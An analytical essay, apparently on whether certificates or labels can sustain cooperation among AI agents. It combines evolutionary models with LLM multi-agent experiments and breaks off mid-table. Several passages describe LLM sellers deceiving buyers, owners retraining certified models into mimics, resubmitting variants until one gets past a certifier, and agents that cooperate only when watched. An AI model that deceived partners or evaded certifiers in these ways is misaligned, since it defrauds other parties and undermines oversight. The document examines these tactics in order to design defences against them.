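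Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, followed the process further and allowed the handshake to be costly. Imitators destroy cooperation based on one handshake, new cooperators establish another, and the cycle repeats. As mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs on average half the time. The abstract of the journal version (2001, same title) gives only "a positive fraction of the time". In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. It did best when the payoff from mutual cooperation was much higher than from mutual defection and only slightly lower than from exploiting a cooperator.

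A digitally signed certificate gives cooperators a signal that others cannot simply forge. But an owner can obtain the certificate for a cooperative model and then retrain the model to defect, leaving a defector with a cooperator's certificate.

### How tight the link has to be

A perfect link between mark and behaviour is rare, and without any link mimics invade at once, so Jansen and van Baalen (2006) simulated the cases in between. One gene determined the mark and another the behaviour, and individuals interacted with neighbours. Cooperation persisted when the link between the two genes was loose but not absent. Defectors acquired any mark that became common, and cooperation survived by shifting to another mark. Jansen and van Baalen called this "beard chromodynamics" because the colour of the beard keeps changing. In *Sympathy and similarity* (2009), a short history of these models, Sigmund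 describes the required link as neither too tight nor too loose.

Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, removed the neighbourhoods and derived a formula. In their model, cooperators help everyone who has their own mark. Agents tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally they change at random. Let u be the rate of changes that alter only the behaviour, and v the rate of changes that alter the behaviour and the mark together. When changes are rare and payoffs influence copying only weakly, cooperators outnumber defectors over the long run if

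b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

A high u hurts cooperation because it turns cooperators into mimics, while a high v helps because it can turn a defector into a cooperator with a new mark that no defector carries yet.

If one gene completely controls both the mark and the behaviour, cooperators prevail whenever the benefit of cooperation exceeds its cost. The benefit must be far larger if separate genes control them, because a mutation rarely changes both traits at once. For example, if ten bits encode the mark, one bit encodes the behaviour, and each bit flips with probability 0.001, the benefit must be about 200 times the cost. Traulsen and Nowak conclude that the cooperators in Jansen and van Baalen's model depended on interacting with their neighbours.

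Traulsen and Nowak also consider a cultural version, in which people invent and imitate combinations of mark and behaviour and every change is equally likely. With K marks, the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). The ratio must exceed 3 with two marks, 1.5 with five and 1.2 with eleven. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 is therefore on the boundary for two marks. Sigmund describes another model without neighbourhoods, by Antal and colleagues, which has unlimited marks but still needs a ratio slightly above 2 in the best case. These thresholds depend heavily on how mutations work, and Sigmund notes that there were no data on this.

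In one run with 50 agents, defectors invaded the first group of cooperators after about 1,200 steps. Cooperation returned under a new mark at about step 4,500, and defectors invaded again at about step 6,000. Cooperators can therefore outnumber defectors on average even if there are long periods in which nobody cooperates. Traulsen and Nowak also found that cooperation is harder to establish in very large populations, because a few defectors with every mark are always present, so no new mark is safe from them.

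For AI agents, u is high if successors inherit a label automatically, since fine-tuning can then change the behaviour and leave the label in place. A rule that voids the label whenever anyone modifies the model would lower u, but not to 0, because new instructions can change behaviour without modifying the model.

### Stronger cheats and other population structures

The results also depend on what kind of cheating a model allows. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) simulated agents that helped any partner whose mark was similar enough to their own, and the agents helped in 73.6 percent of meetings. But they could not refuse a partner with an identical mark, so true mimics could not arise. When Roberts and Sherratt (2002) allowed refusal, the rate fell to 1.5 percent. Spector and Klein (2006) raised it to 84 percent by letting agents meet only their immediate neighbours and making mutations rarer.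 Later simulations added agents that display a mark but have permanently lost the ability to help. These agents took over every simulated population, usually within 10 to 20 generations, even when agents met only their neighbours. Unlike these agents, an exploitative AI model could be retrained to cooperate, but its owner has little reason to do so while benefiting from the exploitation.

Neighbourhoods help because offspring stay close to their parents, so neighbours tend to be relatives. Gardner and West therefore object that Jansen and van Baalen modelled kin recognition rather than a green beard. Relatives share most of their genes, so a shared mark is evidence of a shared disposition even when different genes control the two. A label showing that two agents came from the same base model could work in this way, but only to the extent that the model's descendants resemble each other. On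 an open platform, where an agent may deal with anyone, agents would not have the extra protection of meeting mostly relatives.

Grouping similar agents together can also have a downside. In the *Evil green beards* (2014) model, marks produce the usual cycles of cooperation and defection when individuals meet more or less at random. When individuals mostly meet their own kind, cooperation could evolve without marks, but they use the marks to withhold help from outsiders. If agents from one company dealt mainly with each other, they could similarly use labels to refuse outside agents that would have cooperated.

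### Simulations with costly signals

The marks in most of these models cost nothing, but Abolhasani and colleagues simulated a population of 1,800 agents that choose among 100 signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherits its probability of sending each signal and its response to each signal, which is whether to cooperate with a partner who sends it. In each generation, the agents play once in random pairs, and an agent's payoff is what it earns in the game minus the cost of the signal it sent. Offspring then replace the whole population, and agents with higher payoffs are much more likely to become parents. About one offspring in a thousand becomes more inclined to send a randomly chosen signal, and about one in a thousand has ten of its 100 responses reset at random.

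Abolhasani and colleagues ran the simulation for 100,000 generations each on the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates.

| Payoff to an agent that | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
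| cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| cooperates with a defector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| defects against a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| defects against a defector | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, almost all agents came to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, cooperation stayed well above zero, but agents defected more often than they cooperated. The most common outcome there was that one agent cooperated and the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. Signals therefore sustained cooperation but did not protect cooperators from exploitation. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation led to more of it, while very strong selection led to more mutual defection.

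Some costly signals became common in all three games. A signal's popularity depended more on its net return, which is what its senders earned minus the signal's cost, than on its cost alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, successful signals lost their value once defectors exploited them, and the population moved on to others. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperator earns less than cooperating with one, the population settled on a few low-cost signals.

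Abolhasani and colleagues also placed 1,600 agents on a grid where each played its four neighbours and offspring stayed nearby. Cooperation rose substantially in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game because neighbours tended to interpret signals the same way. When the researchers mixed the games at random, cooperation barely changed as the mix shifted between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, but it declined gradually as the prisoner's dilemma replaced the stag hunt.

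To find out what kept cooperation alive, they wrote a simpler theory that tracks only how common each signal is and how many agents cooperate in response to it. The theory ignores any association between the signals an agent sends and the way it responds to others. If x is the average chance that a partner cooperates, cooperating instead of defecting changes an agent's payoff by

(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x),

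where R, S, T and P are the payoffs in the table from top to bottom. In the prisoner's dilemma this equals −1 − x. It is negative for every x, so cooperation dies out. In the snowdrift game it equals 1 − 3x, which pushes x towards one third, and in the stag hunt it equals 3x − 1, so cooperation grows once x is above one third. The simple theory therefore reproduces the general pattern in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, but not the partial cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

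The simple theory leaves out an association between signals and responses. In the full simulation, offspring inherit both together, so for a while the agents that send a new signal may also be the ones that cooperate with its senders. Abolhasani and colleagues represented this by adding a bonus for cooperating with the sender of a rare signal, and a smaller one for sending it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they set the first bonus at 1.4 times the combined share of all other signals. For a signal with a 1 percent share, cooperation then gives a higher payoff than defection as long as x is below about 0.39. For a signal with a share above about 29 percent, it never does. With these bonuses, the simple theory also produced partial cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This shows that temporary protection of rare signals would be enough to produce it, although Abolhasani and colleagues chose the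 bonuses to fit each game rather than deriving them from the inheritance process.

The signals in these models differ from a certificate because nobody tests the senders, and sending a signal reduces the payoffs of cooperators and defectors by the same amount. That reduction is at most 0.5 when exploiting a cooperator earns 2 more than cooperating with one. Cooperation survives because cooperators can switch to a signal that defectors have not yet learned to exploit. Cooperators cannot switch on a platform with one official label, so the certifier has to take the label away from defectors that mimic them.

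### The breeder's equation

The selection benefit depends on which models developers choose as parents. Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of such choices with the breeder's equation,

R = h²S.

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. R and S here are unrelated to the payoffs above. Suppose half of all models are conditional cooperators, but developers prefer labelled models, so 70 percent of the models they build on are cooperators. S is then 20 percentage points. If h² is 0.5, R is 10 points, and 60 percent of the next generation are cooperators.

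A noisy test makes S smaller. If only 55 percent of labelled models are cooperators, S is just 5 points even when every parent chosen is labelled.

The equation also assumes that the average would stay the same without selection, which is reasonable if as many defectors' successors turn cooperative as cooperators' successors turn to defection. For example, if 75 percent of cooperators' successors and 25 percent of defectors' successors cooperate, a population that is half cooperative stays that way without selection. If selection raises the cooperative share of parents to 70 percent, the next generation is 60 percent cooperative. If instead half of cooperators' successors cooperate and no defectors' successors do, the heritability is still 0.5, because the two rates still differ by 50 percentage points. But cooperators then make up only 25 percent of the next generation without selection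 and 35 percent with it. Selection adds 10 points in both cases, but in the second case the cooperative share still falls from its original 50 percent.

### How much retesting an inherited label needs

The breeder's equation covers all models, labelled or not. The population model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what can happen among just the holders of a label that successors inherit from their parents.

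Each generation, labelled cooperators have a growth rate of 1 and labelled mimics a growth rate of 1.2, because exploiting cooperators pays and owners copy what pays. A share m of the cooperators' successors lose the disposition but keep the label, so they become mimics. The certifier then retests the labelled models and removes a share q of the mimics. If there are C cooperators and M mimics now, the next generation contains

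C′ = (1 − m)C

M′ = (1 − q)(1.2M + mC).

Without retesting, mimics quickly replace cooperators. With m = 0.1 and a population that starts fully cooperative, the cooperators' share falls to 90 percent after one generation, 79 percent after two and 48 percent after five.

With retesting, the existing mimics multiply by (1 − q) × 1.2 per generation and the cooperators by 1 − m. Cooperators keep a lasting share of the label only if

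(1 − q) × 1.2 < 1 − m.

For m = 0.1, the right side is 0.9, so q must exceed 0.25. Above that threshold, the ratio of mimics to cooperators settles at

M/C = (1 − q)m / [(1 − m) − 1.2(1 − q)].

If q is 0.5, the ratio is 0.05/0.3, or one mimic for every six cooperators, which leaves about 86 percent of labelled agents cooperative.

| Share of mimics removed per generation (q) | Long-run share of cooperators among labelled agents (m = 0.1) |
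|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0% |
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 99% |

A certifier just above the threshold preserves the label, but more than half of the label's holders may be mimics. q depends on coverage as well as accuracy. A certifier that tests half of all successors and catches 80 percent of the mimics it tests has a q of only 0.4.

If every successor keeps its parent's disposition, m is 0 and the condition becomes q > 1/6. Retesting above that rate eventually removes every mimic, since no new ones arise. Below that rate, mimics take over if at least one had the label at the start. Without retesting, mimics would grow from 1 percent of labelled agents to half in about 25 generations. With q at 0.1, this would take about 60 generations.

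A fee or stake that makes exploitation unprofitable would lower the mimics' growth rate, but it would not replace retesting. Suppose mimics grow at only 0.8, m is 0.1 and nobody retests. The label survives, but in the long run half of its holders are mimics, because fine-tuning keeps producing new ones. Retesting that removed half of the mimics each generation would raise the cooperators' share to 91 percent.

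If the retest also wrongly removes a tenth of the cooperators, q has to exceed 0.325 in the original example, and a q of 0.5 leaves 81 percent of labelled agents cooperative instead of 86 percent.

The model holds the growth rates fixed, although in practice they would change. As mimics spread, partners would trust the label less and mimics would earn less from it, but so would cooperators. The growth rates matter only relative to each other. At the rates given, the number of labelled cooperators shrinks by 10 percent per generation, so keeping it steady would require the certifier to admit new ones or the whole market to grow.

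### Where the comparison with breeding breaks down

Evolutionary models fit AI agents only under certain conditions, which in *Interactive Alignment* (2026) include that agents make decisions affecting one another and that successful agents can spread all or part of their code. The paper presents its model as an abstraction of a speculative far future, but it also cites recent incident reports in which AI agents shared information and goals on an improvised message board, and successor agents adopted an interpretation they found there. Agents can therefore pick up dispositions from text without descending from the agent that wrote it. Strategies can also spread by imitation, as in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which models 512 people running AI assistants. A certifier could not trace either kind of spread through lines of descent.

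Where models do have parents, fine-tuning can pass on what the parent learned, which Lo and Zhao compare to Lamarckian inheritance. Distillation is less reliable, because the student is trained on only a sample of its teacher's behaviour. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to generations of models. Gilestro calculates that something that occurs in one output in a thousand has only a 63 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a thousand. Once a label works well, conditional cooperators may rarely meet defectors, so their outputs may contain few examples of refusing to help one. A student could then learn to help without learning to refuse defectors, which would make it easy to exploit. However, neural networks do not copy samples exactly, and some of those Gilestro tested also assigned probability to things absent from their training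 data.

Developers also change models deliberately. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found, using the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes should produce the opposite pattern, so developers tend to alter different copies of a model in the same direction. This evidence concerns descriptions, not behaviour, but it is a reason not to treat m as a small, constant error rate. If a new commercial use rewards hard bargaining, many developers may train cooperation out of their copies at the same time. An owner who wants a mimic can also start from a certified model and remove the disposition.

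A label and a disposition can also be passed on separately. A licence is comparable to a label because an uploader can change it without changing the model's weights. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs in the same data, 15 percent of the children had a different licence from their parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to more permissive ones, in some cases contrary to the parent's terms. A certificate stored as an editable line in a model's description would be just as easy to add or keep. Distillation creates the reverse problem, because a student can inherit a certified teacher's cooperative disposition without the label.

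Merging combines several trained models by averaging their weights, which leaves it unclear whether the merged model should inherit a parent's label. Gilestro notes that an update held by only one of N parents enters the average at 1/N of its strength. If one certified parent were merged with three others, the change that made it cooperative would therefore enter at a quarter of its strength, and the certifier would have to treat the result as a new model.

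Developers have an advantage over nature because they can produce many candidates and keep the best. In Gilestro's simulations, choosing the offspring that scored highest on an outside check recovered gains that blindly combining parents had lost. If half of all successors keep the disposition, a developer who makes five independent candidates and tests each accurately has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that does. A dishonest owner can use the same method to get past the certifier. If the test catches 80 percent of mimics and its errors are independent, an owner who submits ten variants has an 89 percent chance that at least one passes. For that owner, the effective q is about 0.11 instead of 0.8, well below the 0.25 needed in the example above. A certifier could counter this by charging for each attempt and counting an owner's earlier failures against the next application.

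## Experiments with labels, deposits and signals among AI agents

The theory so far assumes that agents respond to labels and penalties according to their payoffs. Researchers have begun to test this by having language models trade with one another or play simple games under different rules. The experiment closest to a test of a costly certificate is a simulated market in which sellers can back claims about their goods with a deposit. Deception fell sharply when deposits were available, but other experiments suggest that many models respond to a label regardless of what backs it.

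### A market with deposits

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers decide whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying. The platform sets the price at 8 for goods advertised as high quality and 3 for the rest. High-quality goods cost 4 to make and low-quality goods cost 2, so deception pays best:

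| Goods made | Advertised as | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality | High quality | 6 | −4 |

In one version of the market, sellers risk only their ratings. In the other, they can also attach a deposit of 8 to a high-quality claim. A buyer who received low-quality goods can then pay 1 to challenge the claim. The buyer gets the deposit, which turns the seller's gain of 6 into a loss of 2 and the buyer's loss of 4 into a gain of 3. If the claim was true, the seller gets the deposit back.

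This kind of stake can separate honest sellers from deceivers in a single meeting. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, deceiving with a deposit earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the honest seller's 4 once p exceeds a quarter. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, since paying 1 brings in 8. Lei and colleagues show an equilibrium in which honest sellers attach deposits to their high-quality goods and buyers refuse any high-quality claim without one. A deceiver then loses 2 with a deposit and cannot sell without one. This holds even when sellers know which round is the last, because each round settles its own deposits.

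These were the averages per run, over five runs of each version:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Deception fell from 13 percent of all sales to 3 percent. When sellers had only ratings to lose, deception came up in their written reasoning mainly in the last three rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them much. The market with deposits had no such late rise.

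### Why deception fell

The separating equilibrium doesn't explain these results well because it requires selective buyers, and these buyers had ample budgets and bought everything on offer. Lei and colleagues point out that, with such buyers, a seller that cares only about profit would advertise all its goods falsely and never attach a deposit. The sellers deceived far less than that, even when ratings were the only restraint.

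The accounts show no forfeited deposits either. Sellers earned 84 in total from the 14 remaining deceptive sales, the full 6 on each, and the buyers' total gain is correct only if they lost 4 on each. Either these sellers had attached no deposit or no buyer challenged them. Lei and colleagues do not report how many listings carried a deposit, so it is unclear which.

The sellers may have become more honest just because their instructions now described a penalty for false claims. Replacing the deposit with a free badge would help separate the effect of the money from that of the wording. Lei and colleagues outline a related test, in which sellers also announce their plans at no cost, but they give no results.

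They did test whether deposits still worked when sellers received bad news. After a message about rising platform fees, deceptive sales averaged 7.4 with ratings only and 0 with deposits. After a message about an urgent loan payment, the averages were 9.6 and 1.0. But after a message that competitors had cut their prices by 18 to 25 percent, the averages were 9.8 and 8.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance with five runs.

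Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war makes deposits less effective by reducing the profit from honest sales. But prices in the simulation never changed, so honest sales were as profitable as before. If the effect is real, the message about a price war caused it alone, and anyone able to post in the sellers' channel could weaken the deposits in the same way. The figures are also hard to compare with the main experiment, because sellers in these runs could talk to one another and deceived much less than in the main experiment, even without deposits.

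The simulation also makes enforcement easier than it would be in practice. The platform always knows the true quality, so no honest seller loses a deposit by mistake, whereas in the earlier calculations wrongful forfeits can drive cooperators away. Conditional cooperation would be harder to judge than the quality of goods, because an agent that refuses to help a defector is behaving as labelled. A deposit also covers only one listing, so a seller who advertises honestly on that listing can still deceive buyers on others that carry no deposit.

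### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the deposit experiment with a newer model. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mehta and others in which language-model sellers faced human buyers, and deposits reduced cheating there too.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and may be a poor guide to current agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it was the only one of six models that often cooperated when agents met only once, doing so about half the time in most games. It sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". In a market like TruthMarketTwin, newer models might deceive more than GPT-4o when deception is profitable, and less when it isn't.

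*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 in a related market without deposits. Four experts compete to treat four customers, each of whom has a small problem or a big one. Only the experts can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. As with car repairs, a customer can pay for unnecessary work or get work that doesn't fix the problem.

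When customers met experts only once, these markets mostly broke down because customers stayed away. They worked when a liability rule required experts to solve every customer's problem, or when experts were instructed to value overall efficiency. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers came back, but experts kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about others. Letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before had small and inconsistent effects.

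One version of this market contains a signal of honesty that customers can check for free. Customers can see which treatment they received, and the expert has to charge the matching price. An expert that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. An expert that earns more on one treatment has a reason to choose it even when it is wrong. In theory, customers should notice this and go only to experts with equal margins. But the GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked at how low the prices were, and the market did no better than one without the signal. A label could fail in the same way if the agents it should protect choose partners on price. A platform could prevent this by admitting only labelled agents.

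### Similarity scores as labels

Other agents may pay too much attention to a label. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100 percent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, eight of the nine models almost always defected, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random. With a score, six of those eight went from never cooperating at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

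The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff. Many treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. Suppose an agent in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 believes that its partner will copy its choice with probability s and otherwise refuse to help. Helping earns 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1 on average and refusing earns 0, so helping is better when s is above one third. In the game Kundu and colleagues used, the threshold is one half.

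Two models reacted differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, typically reasoning that its choice could not influence a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at higher scores.

Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The stated sources were moral dilemmas, decision problems, personality tests, expert-level exam questions, and random coin tosses and die rolls, which carry no information about a partner. The source made little or no difference to most of the models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to the random scores too. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted them, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100 percent. In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok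 and Qwen had cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues warn that such a score may be only a "persuasive label". If agents trust a worthless label as readily as a sound one, a certifier that does no testing can attract as much business as a careful one, and mimics will prefer the careless certifier. The platform or the agents' owners would then have to decide which certifiers to accept.

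Letting agents check each other may not help. In another part of the study, models read a partner's answers and reasoning and judged for themselves how similar the partner was to them. The models' answers to the exam questions agreed so rarely that, with similarity scores based on agreement, they almost always defected. The average payoff was 1.02, where each agent earns 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. When the models judged similarity themselves, they rated it much higher than their answers supported and cooperated more, which raised the average payoff to 1.62.

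A high similarity score implies that an agent's partner will defect if the agent does. A label for conditional cooperation instead suggests that the partner will cooperate, which could tempt a selfish agent to exploit it. Models that cooperate with similar partners therefore might not cooperate with labelled ones.

### Labels that divide groups

Labels can also do harm when agents have no conflict of interest. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave groups of 9 to 25 agents a shared task, such as electing a leader. Each group mixed several families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others of its choice. The agents could see each member's family in some runs but not in others. The task gave them no reason to favour their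 own family.

When the labels were visible, agents grouped with others that had the same label. Averaged over the tasks, labelled groups used 30 percent more rounds and generated 55 percent more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The table shows each result as a ratio to groups without labels, so 1.4 means 40 percent more:

| Task | Agents | Rounds | Tokens | Success rate |
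|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a leader | 9 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| | 12 | 1.46 | 1.82 | 0.86 |
| | 25 | 1.38 | 1.86 | 0.85 |
| Vote members out | 9 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 0.89 |
| | 12 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| Answer science questions | 9 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| | 12 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, to test whether the agents were reacting to the labels or to real similarities between models. They scored how closely the clusters of agreeing agents matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In the two voting games, groups without labels scored at most 0.08 against their true families, and groups with true labels scored 0.24 to 0.76. With shuffled labels, the clusters still matched the false labels, at 0.18 to 0.69, and mostly had little relation to the true families. Arbitrary colour names also divided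 the groups.

Cooperation labels are meant to divide agents, but a visible label might slow agents down for no benefit when labelled and unlabelled ones share a task and have nothing to gain from exploiting each other. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents and showing them only to the software that assigns the work. A platform could handle certificates similarly, checking them itself when it pairs agents for risky deals and not displaying them elsewhere.

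### Free messages and costly punishment

Language models respond to costless messages, at least in repeated games, even though such messages prove nothing about the sender. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open-weight models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, with or without a non-binding, one-sentence message before each round.

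Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Lorè and colleagues compared the two conditions for each combination of model, game and story setting. With messages, behaviour was significantly steadier in 71 of 96 comparisons and less steady in five. Messages also made mutual cooperation 26 to 30 percentage points more common in each game, and average payoffs rose.

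Much of this improvement came from Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, these two models usually switched actions every round, even when one action was always better. With messages, they largely stopped. For the other two models, switching fell by only 15 and 8 percentage points. Lorè and colleagues measured whether players stuck to an action, not whether their messages were true, so the results do not show that messages help an agent recognise a defector. They do show that words alone may change behaviour, so an experiment with a costly label needs a free label for comparison.

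An act that costs something can be better evidence. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used GPT-4o agents to repeat an earlier experiment on people. One agent, the observer, sees a player keep $10 without sharing it and can pay $2 to have the player fined $6. A new agent then learns whether the observer punished the player and decides how much money to send the observer. The experimenters triple that amount, and the observer chooses how much of the tripled sum to return.

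Agents sent 50 percent of their money to observers that had punished and 41 percent to those that had not. Punishers were more trustworthy, returning 55 percent of the tripled sum compared with 45 percent for non-punishers. Each dollar sent therefore brought back $1.65 from a punisher and $1.35 from a non-punisher, so agents would have earned the most by sending everything to both kinds. The share of observers that punished fell from 64.8 to 48.9 percent when they knew that nobody would learn of their choice, so some punished only for their reputation.

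The signal worked only because Cross and colleagues gave each agent a personality and prompted it to think about what kind of partner it faced. Without the personalities, every observer punished, so punishing revealed nothing about an observer, as in a pooling equilibrium. Without the prompt, agents sent almost the same amount to punishers and non-punishers, although punishers were still more trustworthy. Punishing cost every observer the same $2, so observers differed in whether they punished because of their assigned personalities. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o can act on a costly signal when prompted to, but it does not show that the cost itself separates different models.

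### Labels compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared four other ways to support cooperation, using the same models and the same four games. They prove that each mechanism can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish players, although for reputation the strongest version of the proof requires the fuller records. Large differences in the results therefore reflect how well the models use each mechanism.

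With contracts, the agents propose payments that depend on each player's actions, then vote on the proposals. With mediation, they vote on a rule for a third party that acts for any player that delegates to it. A typical rule would be to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. Such a mediator cooperates conditionally, and everyone can read its strategy.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The table sets the results beside the average scores, on the same scale as before, where 1 is full cooperation:

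| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | not simulated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not simulated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

A label backed by a deposit resembles a contract because it changes what an agent earns by defecting, while a label without a deposit is closer to a reputation because it only gives the partner information. The models were poor at using such information. They nearly always defected against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If they treated labels the same way, a cooperator could be worse off with a label than without one.

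The similarity scores don't fit this pattern, although they too are only information. With them, models achieved between 2 and 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the test and how the score was calculated. The best result is similar to that for contracts, though Kundu and colleagues used somewhat different models and call the comparison rough. A single number may be easier for a model to act on than a history. That would favour labels, but it would also make false labels more effective.

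The last column of the table is encouraging because it suggests that competition between models can reward cooperation when the right mechanism is in place. But the simulation only changes how common each of the six models is and never adds a new one, so no mimic can appear. Mimics destroyed cooperation in most of the population models described earlier.

### From simulated games to deployed agents

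Results for one model may not hold for the next. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an auction in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy, whatever the others do. One model followed this strategy almost perfectly, while another barely followed it at all. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people. Prices approached the equilibrium more slowly than in human markets or not at all, and trading behaviour differed considerably between model families. A certifier therefore cannot rely on an equilibrium calculation, or on a test of a different model, to predict how agents will respond to its fee or deposit.

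The games are also easier than real deals. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this is because the game is simple or common in their training data. A dispute over whether a supplier cleaned a dataset properly has no well-known solution that a model could recall. The prompts also set each agent a simpler goal, to maximise its own points or profit, whereas a company's instructions may combine profit with legal duties and customer relations.

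A simulated seller that forfeits a deposit loses only points, whereas in a real market the owner loses money and can respond by changing the agent's instructions or replacing its model. An owner may also retrain a model to exploit labelled partners, which nobody does in these experiments. Tewolde lists deceptive opponents, the exploitation of weaker agents and collusion against outsiders among what researchers still have to test.

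Failures in simple games are more informative than successes. If a model cooperates because of a partner's score, even though its instructions say the score was set by a coin toss, it is unlikely to be more careful in a busy market where it knows less about its partners. But a model that uses a label sensibly in a simple game might still fail against an opponent that has learned to imitate the label.

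Simulations also let researchers change one thing at a time, which is difficult in a real market. In the donation game, they could assign groups of current models to one of four conditions: no label, a free label, a label with a deposit or a shuffled label. The agents' simulated owners would decide whether to pay. Comparing the free label with the deposit label would show what the deposit adds, and the shuffled label would show whether partners respond to anything beyond the word "certified". A company could then repeat the most promising version with real deposits in a market for real goods, like the one in which Anthropic employees' agents traded their belongings.

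## Testing whether an agent is a conditional cooperator

A high rate of cooperation does not show that an agent is a conditional cooperator. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen cooperated in every round, whether it kept the same partner or changed partners. People cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with fixed partners and 28.5 percent with changing ones. Qwen's behavior is consistent with either an agent that cooperates with everyone, including defectors, or a conditional cooperator that never met a defector.

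A certifier therefore has to see the agent cooperate with cooperators, stop when a partner defects, and start again after a partner's mistake. The agent also has to behave the same way when the stakes change or the deal is described differently.

The test tasks must also require cooperation. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, trained teams in a grid world where one agent may have to block a laser so that another can pass. The teams succeeded up to 79 percent of the time when a task could be solved without this help, but never more than 0.4 percent of the time when the help was necessary. Individual agents still reached their exits up to 29 percent of the time in the tasks that required help, so counting exits would have greatly overstated how often these teams cooperated.

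### A test with fixed partners

The certifier can use simple programs as partners, so that it knows exactly what each one will do. In the sketch below, the agent plays the donation game with each partner without knowing which round will be the last. The exception is a single meeting with a partner with a record of helping, where the agent learns that nobody will ever find out what it chose.

| Partner | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Agent that cooperates only while watched |
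|---|---|---|---|
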